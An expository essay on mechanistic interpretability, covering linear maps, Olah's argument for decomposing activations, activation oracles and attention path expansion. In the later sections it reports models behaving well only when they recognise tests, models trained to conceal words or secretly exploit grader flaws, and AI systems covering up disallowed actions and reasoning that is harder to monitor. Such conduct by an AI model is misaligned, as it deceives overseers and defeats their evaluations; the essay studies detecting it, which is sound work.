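# Breaking neural network activations into independently understandable parts, and why linearity would make it unnecessary

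## Activations, layers and linear maps

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in numbers that represent an image or a piece of text and outputs numbers that represent an answer. A training procedure adjusts the constants in many small steps to improve the answers. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, so the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover it by studying the constants and the intermediate results of the calculation. In 2022 Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued that this requires splitting the intermediate results into parts that can be understood one at a time, unless the network is linear enough to describe through its inputs and outputs alone. His argument relies on basic facts about layers, vectors and linear maps.

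### Weights, neurons and activation vectors

A network works in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, which the next layer takes in. The list a layer outputs for a particular input is its activation vector. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its number of dimensions is the length of the list. The constants that layers use to compute their outputs are called weights, or parameters. They stay fixed once training has ended, whereas the activations change with each input.

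A typical layer performs two operations. It first multiplies its input by a matrix, a grid of weights, to produce weighted sums. If the input is (1, 2) and the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, −1), the sums are 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and 1×1 − 1×2 = −1. The layer then applies a nonlinearity, a simple function that acts on each sum separately. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so (4, −1) becomes (4, 0). Each unit of the layer is called a neuron, and its value after the nonlinearity is one coordinate of the layer's activation vector. The second neuron is inactive for this input, but for the input (3, −1) the layer outputs (5, 4) and both neurons are active.

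*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neural networks as linear functions interspersed with nonlinearities, with the linear functions making up the vast majority of the arithmetic. But without the nonlinearities, a deep network would be pointless, because a single matrix can do anything that two matrices in a row can. Nonlinearities also let a neuron respond strongly to some patterns and ignore others completely. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) credits this selectivity with letting a network learn far more complex patterns than a purely linear one could.

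### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Layers compute something from this vector and add the result back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one block of a transformer as two additions, where h is the residual stream:

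h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the residual stream equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last block, another matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

The attention step moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own four matrices. The first two produce a "query" at the current position and a "key" at every position the head can look back to. A function called softmax converts the match scores between the query and the keys into positive weights that add up to one, with better matches getting larger weights. The third matrix extracts a "value" vector from each position. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and the fourth matrix converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream.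 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head selects which positions to copy from separately from what to copy.

The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position alone. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity to every entry, and multiplies by another matrix:

MLP(h) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

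Here W₁ and W₂ are the matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants called biases. The neurons of a transformer are the values that come out of the ReLU.

According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A medium-sized model might have a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 32 blocks, each with 32 heads of 128 dimensions. Each MLP layer would then have 16,384 neurons and about 134 million weights in its two matrices, and the heads in each block would have another 67 million weights. Together, the 32 blocks would have about 6.4 billion weights, two-thirds of them in the MLP layers, and more than half a million neuron activations per token. The largest published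 models have a trillion weights or more.

Current models depart from the textbook design but keep its basic pattern of matrices with nonlinear steps between them. Barez and colleagues mention gated MLP layers, as in Meta's Llama 3, which compute two sets of weighted sums, pass one through a nonlinearity, and multiply the two together. They also mention mixture-of-experts layers, as in DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it. This is called layer normalisation, and researchers usually leave it out of their equations.

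### What makes a map linear

A function f from vectors to vectors is linear if it obeys two rules:

- **Additivity:** f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)
- **Scaling:** f(cx) = c·f(x), for any number c

Together, the rules mean that the output for a weighted sum of inputs is the same weighted sum of the individual outputs. The functions that follow these rules are exactly the ones that a matrix can represent.

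Without its ReLU, the small layer from before is the linear function f(a, b) = (2a + b, a − b). It maps (1, 2) to (4, −1) and (3, −1) to (5, 4), and these outputs add up to (9, 3). Adding the inputs first gives (4, 1), which f also maps to (9, 3). Multiplying the input (1, 2) by ten gives the output (40, −10), which is ten times the original output.

With the ReLU back in place, the two inputs give (4, 0) and (5, 4), which add up to (9, 4), but the combined input still gives (9, 3). Additivity fails because the input (1, 2) on its own gives the bottom neuron a value of −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. When the inputs are combined, that −1 instead lowers the bottom neuron's value from 4 to 3. The effect of one part of the input therefore depends on the other parts, so we can't work out what the layer does to each part separately and then add the results.

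Strictly speaking, adding a bias also makes a function nonlinear, because a linear function must turn a list of zeros into a list of zeros. Elhage and colleagues avoid this technicality by giving every vector an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so the biases become ordinary entries of the matrix.

### Bases and directions

The numbers in a vector, called its coordinates, depend on the choice of basis. A basis is a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to build every vector in exactly one way. In the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (3, 1) has coordinates 3 and 1, because it is three times (1, 0) plus one times (0, 1). The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) also form a basis. The same vector is two times (1, 1) plus one times (1, −1), so its coordinates in this basis are 2 and 1.

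Nothing in the architecture makes one coordinate system for the residual stream better than another. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one could rotate the whole stream, by rotating all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. Every coordinate would then be different, so it makes little sense to ask what the 1,000th coordinate stands for.

A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately makes the choice of basis matter. ReLU turns the vector (3, −1) into (3, 0). In the alternative basis, the same vector has the coordinates 1 and 2, and a ReLU applied to those would leave them unchanged because both are positive. Researchers call the axes along which the architecture applies the nonlinearity a privileged basis. The neurons of an MLP layer form one, which is a reason to hope, though no guarantee, that individual neurons stand for something.

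A direction is any fixed vector in activation space, whether or not it lies along an axis. To measure how far an activation vector extends along a direction, we scale the direction to length one, multiply the two vectors entry by entry, and add the products. For the activation vector (3, 1) and the diagonal direction (1, 1), this gives about 2.8. Each neuron's axis is a direction, but there are infinitely many others. For example, in word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction that roughly corresponds to gender.

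### The comparison with a compiled program

The developers of a model have all its weights and can compute any activation vector they like, but they still do not know how it arrives at its answers. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares this to having a program's compiled machine instructions without the source code that a programmer wrote. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) develops the comparison. The weights correspond to the instructions, the network's architecture to the processor that runs them, and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. A neuron, or a direction in activation space, corresponds to a variable, a place in memory that holds one meaningful quantity. Such a quantity in a network is usually called a "feature", though exactly what counts as one is disputed.

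On this view, reverse-engineering a network means recovering something like source code from it, that is, a list of the quantities it represents and a description of how it computes each from earlier ones. In practice, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), this involves breaking the network into simpler components, proposing what each one does, and testing those proposals.

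A weight describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context in which the two appear, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls weights the most natural global components of a network for that reason. But a weight can't be interpreted without knowing what it connects. Olah gives the example of the instruction y = x + 5, which is uninformative to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. In a talk the following year, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olah describes two neurons in an image-recognition network. The weights between them form a small grid, with one entry for each relative position in the image, and the grid is not very interesting by itself. It makes sense once we know that one neuron responds to dog heads that face right and the other to a dog's head together with its neck. The head neuron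 excites the head-and-neck neuron when the head is on the side where it belongs.

The comparison has limits. An ordinary program is compiled from source code, but training, as Olah observes, goes straight from an objective to weights. There may therefore be no tidy original to recover. A computer's hardware also groups memory into bytes, which gives the engineer a first guess at where one variable ends and the next begins. The residual stream has no such grouping. Neurons might provide one in the MLP layers, but many of them respond to several unrelated things.

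### Linear computation and linear encoding

The word "linear" covers two separate claims in this literature, and they are easy to run together. Linear computation is the property that a network, or a stretch of it, is a linear map from its input to its output. Linear encoding is the property that the network stores features as directions, so that an activation vector is approximately a sum

α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

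in which each φ is the fixed direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature for the input at hand. Researchers usually discuss linear encoding under the name "linear representation hypothesis". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

A network can encode features linearly even if it computes them nonlinearly. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let a neuron compute ReLU(a + b − 1). Its output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. This function is not linear, because a linear function that gives 0 when either input alone is 1 would also give 0 when both are. If the layer then multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, the feature "both are on" is represented by a direction. Elhage and colleagues wrote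 in 2022 that features are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input" and that only the step from features to activation vectors is linear. Real language models compute nonlinear functions, but whether their encoding is linear is an empirical question. Sharkey and colleagues report that it often looks strikingly linear.

The reverse case occurs in an even simpler network, one that copies a and b to its output unchanged. Its computation is linear, but no direction encodes the feature "a and b are equal", even though the vector (a, b) determines whether the feature holds. For any score pa + qb + r, the sum over (0, 0) and (1, 1) equals the sum over (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the score cannot be high for both equal pairs and low for both unequal ones. If a and b themselves are the features, the same vector encodes them linearly. Linear encoding, unlike linear computation, therefore depends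 on the choice of features.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah restated linear encoding to match the two rules for linear maps. When several features are present, their vectors add, and when a feature is more intense, its vector grows in proportion. The 2022 wording assumed that every feature occupies a single direction, but this version also allows features that span several dimensions.

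A layer can represent a feature linearly even if no linear formula can read it back out, so *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation vector (1, 1) could then mean that the third feature is present or that the other two are, and no formula can tell which. Even when a feature can be read out, later layers may not use it to produce the output, and Lee and colleagues treat these as separate questions. To find out whether later layers use a feature, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

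## The argument that activations must be broken into parts

Olah's 2022 argument has five premises:

1. A function of many inputs has too many cases for anyone to understand it case by case, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs.
2. The weights are a finite description of what the network does in all of those cases.
3. A weight means something only to a person who understands the activations it connects.
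4. Activation vectors have many dimensions too, so the same exponential difficulty returns.
5. Only special networks are linear enough to describe without their intermediate activations.

Olah concludes that reverse-engineering an ordinary network requires splitting its activations into parts that make sense separately. The special networks in premise 5 include transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers. Olah compares these networks to program functions that a programmer can describe by their arguments and return value alone.

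### Counting the cases

The exponential growth in premise 1 is known as the curse of dimensionality. People usually discuss it as an obstacle to learning, because a network would seem to need an exponential amount of data to learn a function over such a large space. Olah points out that people trying to understand the function face the same obstacle, because they would seem to need an exponential amount of time.

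A function of 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion cases per second would need about 40 trillion years to finish, and each further input would double the time. Language has even more cases, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens.

The number of cases matters much less if the function has the right structure. Suppose it is a sum of 20 pieces that each depend on five inputs of their own:

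f(x) = g₁(x₁, …, x₅) + g₂(x₆, …, x₁₀) + … + g₂₀(x₉₆, …, x₁₀₀)

Each piece has 2⁵ = 32 cases, so 20 × 32 = 640 table entries describe the function completely. To find the output for any of the 10³⁰ combinations of inputs, we look up one entry per piece and add them. This works because no piece depends on another piece's inputs. We also have to find out which inputs belong together. There are about 10⁹⁸ ways to sort 100 inputs into 20 groups of five, though we wouldn't need to try them all.

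Most functions are not sums of this kind. For example, suppose the output is 1 if an odd number of the 100 inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Whether switching on one input raises or lowers the output depends on the other 99, so the function can't be written as a sum of separate pieces. But a short program can compute it by keeping a single bit in memory. The bit starts equal to the first input, and the program flips it for every later input that is 1. That takes 99 steps with four cases each, or 396 table entries. A person who knows what the bit stands for (whether the count so far is odd) understands the function on every possible input. The intermediate variable is what keeps the table small, and Olah hopes to find the equivalent of such variables in a network's activations.

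One objection to premise 1 is that we may only need to understand a network on the inputs it actually receives, which are a small fraction of the possible ones. Almost all combinations of pixel values look like static, and real photographs fill a tiny part of the space, called the data manifold. Olah was once "quite invested" in this approach, but came to think that the data manifold must itself have very many dimensions. Any photograph can be turned into another realistic one by letting an arbitrary object enter the frame from any side, and each choice of object and side is a different way to vary the photograph.

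This reply rests on intuition rather than measurement, but it only requires real photographs to vary in a few dozen independent ways. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If real photographs varied in only 100 independent yes-or-no ways, there would still be about 10³⁰ of them. Even 30 ways would give about a billion, which a computer could process but no person could look through.

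Breaking activations into parts might also help researchers make safety claims that cover unexpected inputs. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of what safety researchers would like to be able to say. Such a claim covers the worst case on unexpected inputs, whereas machine learning normally deals with average performance on expected ones. Olah suggests that researchers might be able to enumerate a complete set of features instead of enumerating inputs, but calls the idea "vague, highly speculative".

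Two other approaches avoid premise 1 by limiting the scope of study. Researchers can study toy networks with so few inputs that every case can be checked, or they can study a large network only near one input, as saliency maps do.

### A finite description that people can understand

In premise 2, Olah relies on code describing a program's behavior without growing exponentially with the number of inputs, and on weights doing the same for a network. A finite description isn't enough, since a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows is finite but useless. The largest language models had hundreds of billions of weights when Olah was writing, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and engineers have often understood such programs eventually. Olah therefore expects reverse-engineering a network to be at least as hard as doing the same for a large, complicated program, with no standard method and no short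 explanation.

A compact description can still be incomprehensible, or comprehensible in a way that doesn't help. For example, a hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can predict how a change to the file will change the string without running the calculation. The code is short and every step is clear, but knowing the steps doesn't give anyone a general account of which files lead to which strings. Language models aren't designed to be unpredictable in this way, and people have recognised some structure in them. But a trained network, unlike an operating system, wasn't written as source code. Premise 2 is therefore a reason to look at the weights, but it doesn't show whether anyone can turn them into an explanation.

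Premise 3 is the most secure of the five, though understanding the activations also depends on understanding the weights. Olah notes that a variable ultimately gets its meaning from the operations that use it. If so, a reverse engineer can't work out what all the activations mean before reading the weights, and has to go back and forth between the two. Some researchers take this as a reason to start by splitting up the weights instead.

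The numbers behind premise 4 are even larger than those for the inputs. The medium-sized model from the previous section has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Recording only whether each coordinate is positive or negative gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible patterns, or about 10¹²³³. Computer memory has as many possible states, and engineers handle this by dividing it into variables. If an activation vector consisted of 4,096 parts that could each be understood alone, 4,096 descriptions would replace 10¹²³³ patterns.

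The real number of parts may be much higher. Large language models have millions of neurons, and Olah thought in 2023 that they probably have many more features than that. At five minutes per feature, a person working nonstop would need 95 years to look at ten million of them, so even after splitting up the activations, no one could study every part. Olah raises this problem in *Interpretability Dreams* and hopes that features are themselves organized. Image-recognition networks contain families of features that differ only in orientation, scale or hue, and some neurons in language models follow the pattern "token X in language Y". Someone who understands such a family doesn't need to study each member.

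Other AI systems could also do the reading. Olah accepts that this may be necessary, but doubts whether people should trust one AI system to check the safety of another. He compares the result to the computer proof of the four color theorem, which established the theorem in a form that people can't follow.

A different suggestion is to divide the network into modules, as programmers divide software, and leave the activations whole. Olah agrees that modules would help, but he argues that a program whose memory has no coherent variables would be "terrifying", while one written as a single giant function is only difficult to understand. He seems right on this point, because modules would still pass activation vectors to each other, and understanding the network would still require knowing what those vectors contain.

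### Whether complete understanding is the right goal

The five premises lead to Olah's conclusion only if the aim is to understand how the network works in general. Someone who wants to know one thing about a model, such as whether it can detect that it is being tested, may not need most of the parts.

Olah argues for the larger aim on the grounds that people are easily misled about neural networks when they start from a question and look for the answer. Suppose a researcher expects an image-recognition network to contain a dog-head detector and trains a linear probe, a formula that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. The probe will seem to find the detector one layer too early, in a layer that only has detectors for snouts, fur, eyes and so on, because together these predict a dog head very accurately. A bottom-up account of features and weights would show the mistake.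 Olah thinks of such an account as a foundation to which researchers could reduce any claim about a model when they need to check it, even if they mostly work at a higher level.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team no longer pursues that aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and finds a proxy task, where measurable success would be evidence of progress. It starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. Nanda and colleagues recommend designing new methods only after these have failed.

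The argument's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in activation space that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of the model to do this, but they did need to isolate one part of its activations. Subtracting one direction and leaving everything else alone only makes sense if that direction stands for something that can vary separately from the rest.

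The team was also influenced by its own experience with sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries in a long list of directions, and the team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to find an interpretable form for any activation. Nanda and colleagues write that after six months they had learned little about whether this was possible. They had been measuring how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations, but nobody knew what a given amount of error meant. They learned more from tests on practical tasks, where the results were often disappointing. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on the parts the autoencoders found would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

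DeepMind's team rejects the argument's aim but does not refute any of its premises. It considers near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach and thinks partial understanding is useful enough. It does not rule out that the ambitious approach could work with more time, and does not want everyone to stop pursuing it. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises Nanda's personal view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead".

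Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter on the announcement argued that nobody can predict the practical benefit of the most important breakthroughs, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum reply, argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not anybody understood more. This is a fair worry about proxy tasks. But DeepMind's team spent months measuring reconstruction error, which suggests that work aimed at understanding can also optimize for the wrong metric.

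Anthropic, where Olah's argument originated, has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026 the team said it was concentrating more on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

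One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that investigators want to know what led Claude and other systems to attack real computer systems and try to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey also writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors on such translations, although it does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

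### Translating whole activation vectors into text

Translation methods challenge Olah's conclusion more directly, because they convert a whole activation vector into English without splitting it first.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original model's activations. They give the copy a prompt with a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder token. After the copy's second layer, they add the activation vector v to the residual stream h at the placeholder:

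h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. If h has length 10 and v has length 2, v becomes five times longer. The oracle is trained on about a million examples. In some, it must answer questions about the original model's instructions or classify a text. In others, it must predict the words before or after the position the activation came from.

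The researchers then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. In a game called Taboo, the model gives hints about a word such as "gold" without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, where the model follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. On three of four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every competing method, including those that use only the model's outputs.

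Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the public versions in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* and found many answers too vague to be either right or wrong. When asked for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. The researchers also attribute many apparent successes to text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that, as any language model could if given the text.

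Text inversion can't fully explain the oracles' correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favorite food, then gave oracles the activations from a prompt that contained only a name. The oracles for three open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The prompt didn't contain the answers, so the oracles must have extracted some information beyond its text, though not much.

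Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data and supplied activations from five neighboring layers at once. The average score on their tests, where 0 is chance level, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They also found a way to filter out bad answers with little compute, by asking the oracle ten times and keeping only answers that at least eight of the ten agreed on. On a version of the Taboo task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of the items. The improved oracles still hallucinate frequently, and after extra training on some narrow tasks, they did no better than simple linear probes, which read off a single direction.

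An oracle has to be asked a question, and the wording of the question can suggest the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no question. Two copies of a model are trained together. One turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for small reconstruction errors, so the first copy has to put as much information about the vector as possible into the text.

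They measure the result as

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation vector, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation is missing from the text. The reward doesn't require the text to be readable. Summaries from another model provide a starting style, and a penalty keeps the output from drifting too far. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to be using a hidden code.

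The translations have led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translations referred to the user as a Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka, which had seemed to be the trigger. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

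In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a modified Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictitious study of flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and then trained it to exploit those flaws secretly. Agents given text descriptions of the model's activations could find the cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the network that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of the modified model, so its weights already contained traces of the fictitious study. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the answer came from the activations and how much from those weights.

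False statements are common in these descriptions, and further training doesn't make them rarer. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Statements are more often true when they describe the general theme or recur at several positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only statements about the input text. The reason to use the method is to learn what the model was "thinking", and there is usually nothing to check those statements against.

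The method also takes a lot of compute. It produces about 500 tokens of text per activation vector, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens. The researchers consider the method impractical at roughly that scale. Simpler tools such as Anthropic's Jacobian lens read out concepts with a single linear map per layer.

Proponents of translation methods accept premise 4, that activation vectors are too complex to understand as they are, but deny that the vectors must therefore be broken into parts, because another network can read the whole vector and describe it. But that network has billions of weights of its own, and nobody understands how it arrives at its description. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and call their approach "black-box interpretability".

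The text also has parts, because people can consider and edit its statements one at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual statements from a description and found that removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. They also took a description of a model that was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit-related words to their mouse equivalents, and had the second copy turn both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But these are parts of a description, and the researchers can't tell which portion of the original vector led to which statement. They also can't use the text to find out what a particular weight connects, which premise 3 requires.

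## How linearity lets one skip the intermediate activations

Translating activations into text still requires something to read every activation vector. In a linear network, the activations don't need to be read, because a table of inputs and outputs describes the network completely. Olah allows this exception in premise 5, and with some extra work it extends to attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers.

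### Testing, adding and collapsing

We need n tests to fully determine a linear map with n inputs. Each test sets one input to 1 and the others to 0, and the output is one column of the map's matrix. For example, the function f(a, b) = (2a + b, a − b) from earlier maps (1, 0) to (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, −1). We therefore know, without running the function again, that it maps (3, −1) to 3×(2, 1) − 1×(1, −1) = (5, 4).

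A function of 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ cases, but if it is linear, 100 tests determine its output in all of them. Similarly, a linear map on a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions takes 4,096 tests. The tests are only enough if we already know that the map is linear. For example, the functions 2a + b and 2a + b + ab agree on (1, 0) and (0, 1) but differ on (1, 1). For a neural network, we know from the architecture whether a map is linear.

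The effects of the inputs also add. Raising the first input of f by 1 changes the output by (2, 1), whatever the second input is. So each column of the matrix is a part that we can understand on its own, and we don't have to search for it.

Finally, a stack of linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer, because multiplying by W₁ and then by W₂ is the same as multiplying by the matrix W₂W₁. Fifty linear layers of 1,000 units have 50 million weights between them, but one matrix with a million entries computes the same output without computing the 49 activation vectors in between.

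### A network that copies its input

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no nonlinearity. The first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the second has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). For an input (a, b), the network computes:

hidden layer = (a + b, a − b)

first output = 0.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b) = a

second output = 0.5(a + b) − 0.5(a − b) = b

The input (3, 1) turns into (4, 2) in the hidden layer and back into (3, 1) at the output. W₂W₁ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

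"The network copies its input" is a complete description of what the network does, and it doesn't involve the hidden layer. Someone who started with the hidden units would find that both mix the two inputs. They might label one a "sum" neuron and the other a "difference" neuron, then try to work out why the network needs sums and differences, even though it doesn't need them.

The hidden units could also have been different. If we rotate the hidden layer by multiplying W₁ by a rotation matrix, we can undo the rotation in W₂, and the output stays the same:

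| Clockwise rotation | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a + b | a − b | (a, b) |
| 30° | 1.37a + 0.37b | 0.37a − 1.37b | (a, b) |
| 45° | 1.41a | −1.41b | (a, b) |

At 45 degrees each hidden unit carries a single input, and at 30 degrees each carries an odd mixture. Nothing in the input-output behavior favors one version over another. The same holds for stretching the hidden layer, or for any other change Q that a matrix can undo, because (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁. (A ReLU on the hidden units would take this freedom away.)

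Training procedures often penalize large weights, but this penalty doesn't favor the tidy version over its rotations. The squared weights of the copy network add up to 5. Dividing W₁ by 1.41 and multiplying W₂ by 1.41 lowers the total to 4, the smallest possible for a network that copies two numbers. Every rotated version of the resulting network also has a total of 4.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved the general result for two-layer linear networks. Even the solutions with the smallest weights determine the hidden layer only up to rotations and reflections, and the hidden layer can vary far more when the weights are not limited. They chose weights for a network that solved the task of placing items in a hierarchy perfectly, even though the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

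The hidden layer can matter for other questions. Braun and colleagues also found that a network that must withstand small random changes to its weights has much less freedom, and that similarities between its hidden activations must then reflect the task. Training can also favor particular axes. In theory, the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no special significance, but researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that they do in practice. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its steps separately for each coordinate. Studying only the network's inputs and outputs would not reveal axes that training favored in this way.

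### Freezing the attention pattern

A purely linear language model would be of little use, but Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that much of the same reasoning works for attention-only transformers. They trained models with zero, one and two attention layers. A typical model had 12 heads per layer, 64 dimensions per head and a context length of 2,048 tokens.

At position i, an attention head adds the following to the residual stream:

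head outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, W_V extracts the value vector, and W_O converts it for writing back to the residual stream. Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, which measures how strongly position i attends to position j. These weights together form the head's attention pattern. If the pattern were fixed, the head would only take weighted averages and multiply by matrices, which are both linear operations. The head is nonlinear because it computes the pattern using softmax, which is not linear, and match scores, which multiply one part of the input by another.

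Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which one runs the model on a text and records every attention pattern. One then runs it again, but inserts the recorded patterns instead of letting the heads compute new ones. In the second run, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the tokens.

We write each token as a vector of about 50,000 numbers, one per vocabulary entry, with a 1 for the token itself and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a matrix, W_E, looks up the token's starting vector. The matrix W_U produces the final scores.

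A model with no layers just multiplies by W_E and then by W_U. The product W_U W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token, and it gives the score of each possible next token after each current token. The best such a model can do is learn bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Nobody needs to interpret the starting vector's 768 dimensions because, like the hidden layer of the copy network, they don't appear in the product.

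### Multiplying out the paths

With one attention layer, the residual stream contains the starting vector plus whatever the heads have added. In ordinary algebra, u(1 + k)e is equal to ue + uke, and the same step works for matrices. For a model with one head, it gives:

scoresᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (W_U W_O W_V W_E) tⱼ

where tᵢ is the token at position i. Every further head adds another term like the second. Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion, because each term follows one route through the model from an input token to the output. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had derived the same structure earlier that year while studying what attention can compute. The first term is the direct path, which skips the heads and is the same bigram table as before.

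The product in brackets is the head's OV ("output-value") circuit, which determines what the head writes. It is another token-by-token table. The column for "keep" lists how much each possible next token gains if the head attends fully to "keep". At an attention weight of 0.4, each token gains 0.4 times as much.

The QK circuit (for "query-key") determines where the head looks. The match score between positions i and j is

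match scoreᵢⱼ = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) tⱼ

where W_Q and W_K produce the query and key vectors, and a raised T means that rows and columns swap places. This product is a token-by-token table as well, with one match score for every pair of a current token and an earlier token. The query and key vectors themselves have disappeared. We could rotate both of them together and every match score would stay the same, so their coordinates mean as little as those of the copy network's hidden layer.

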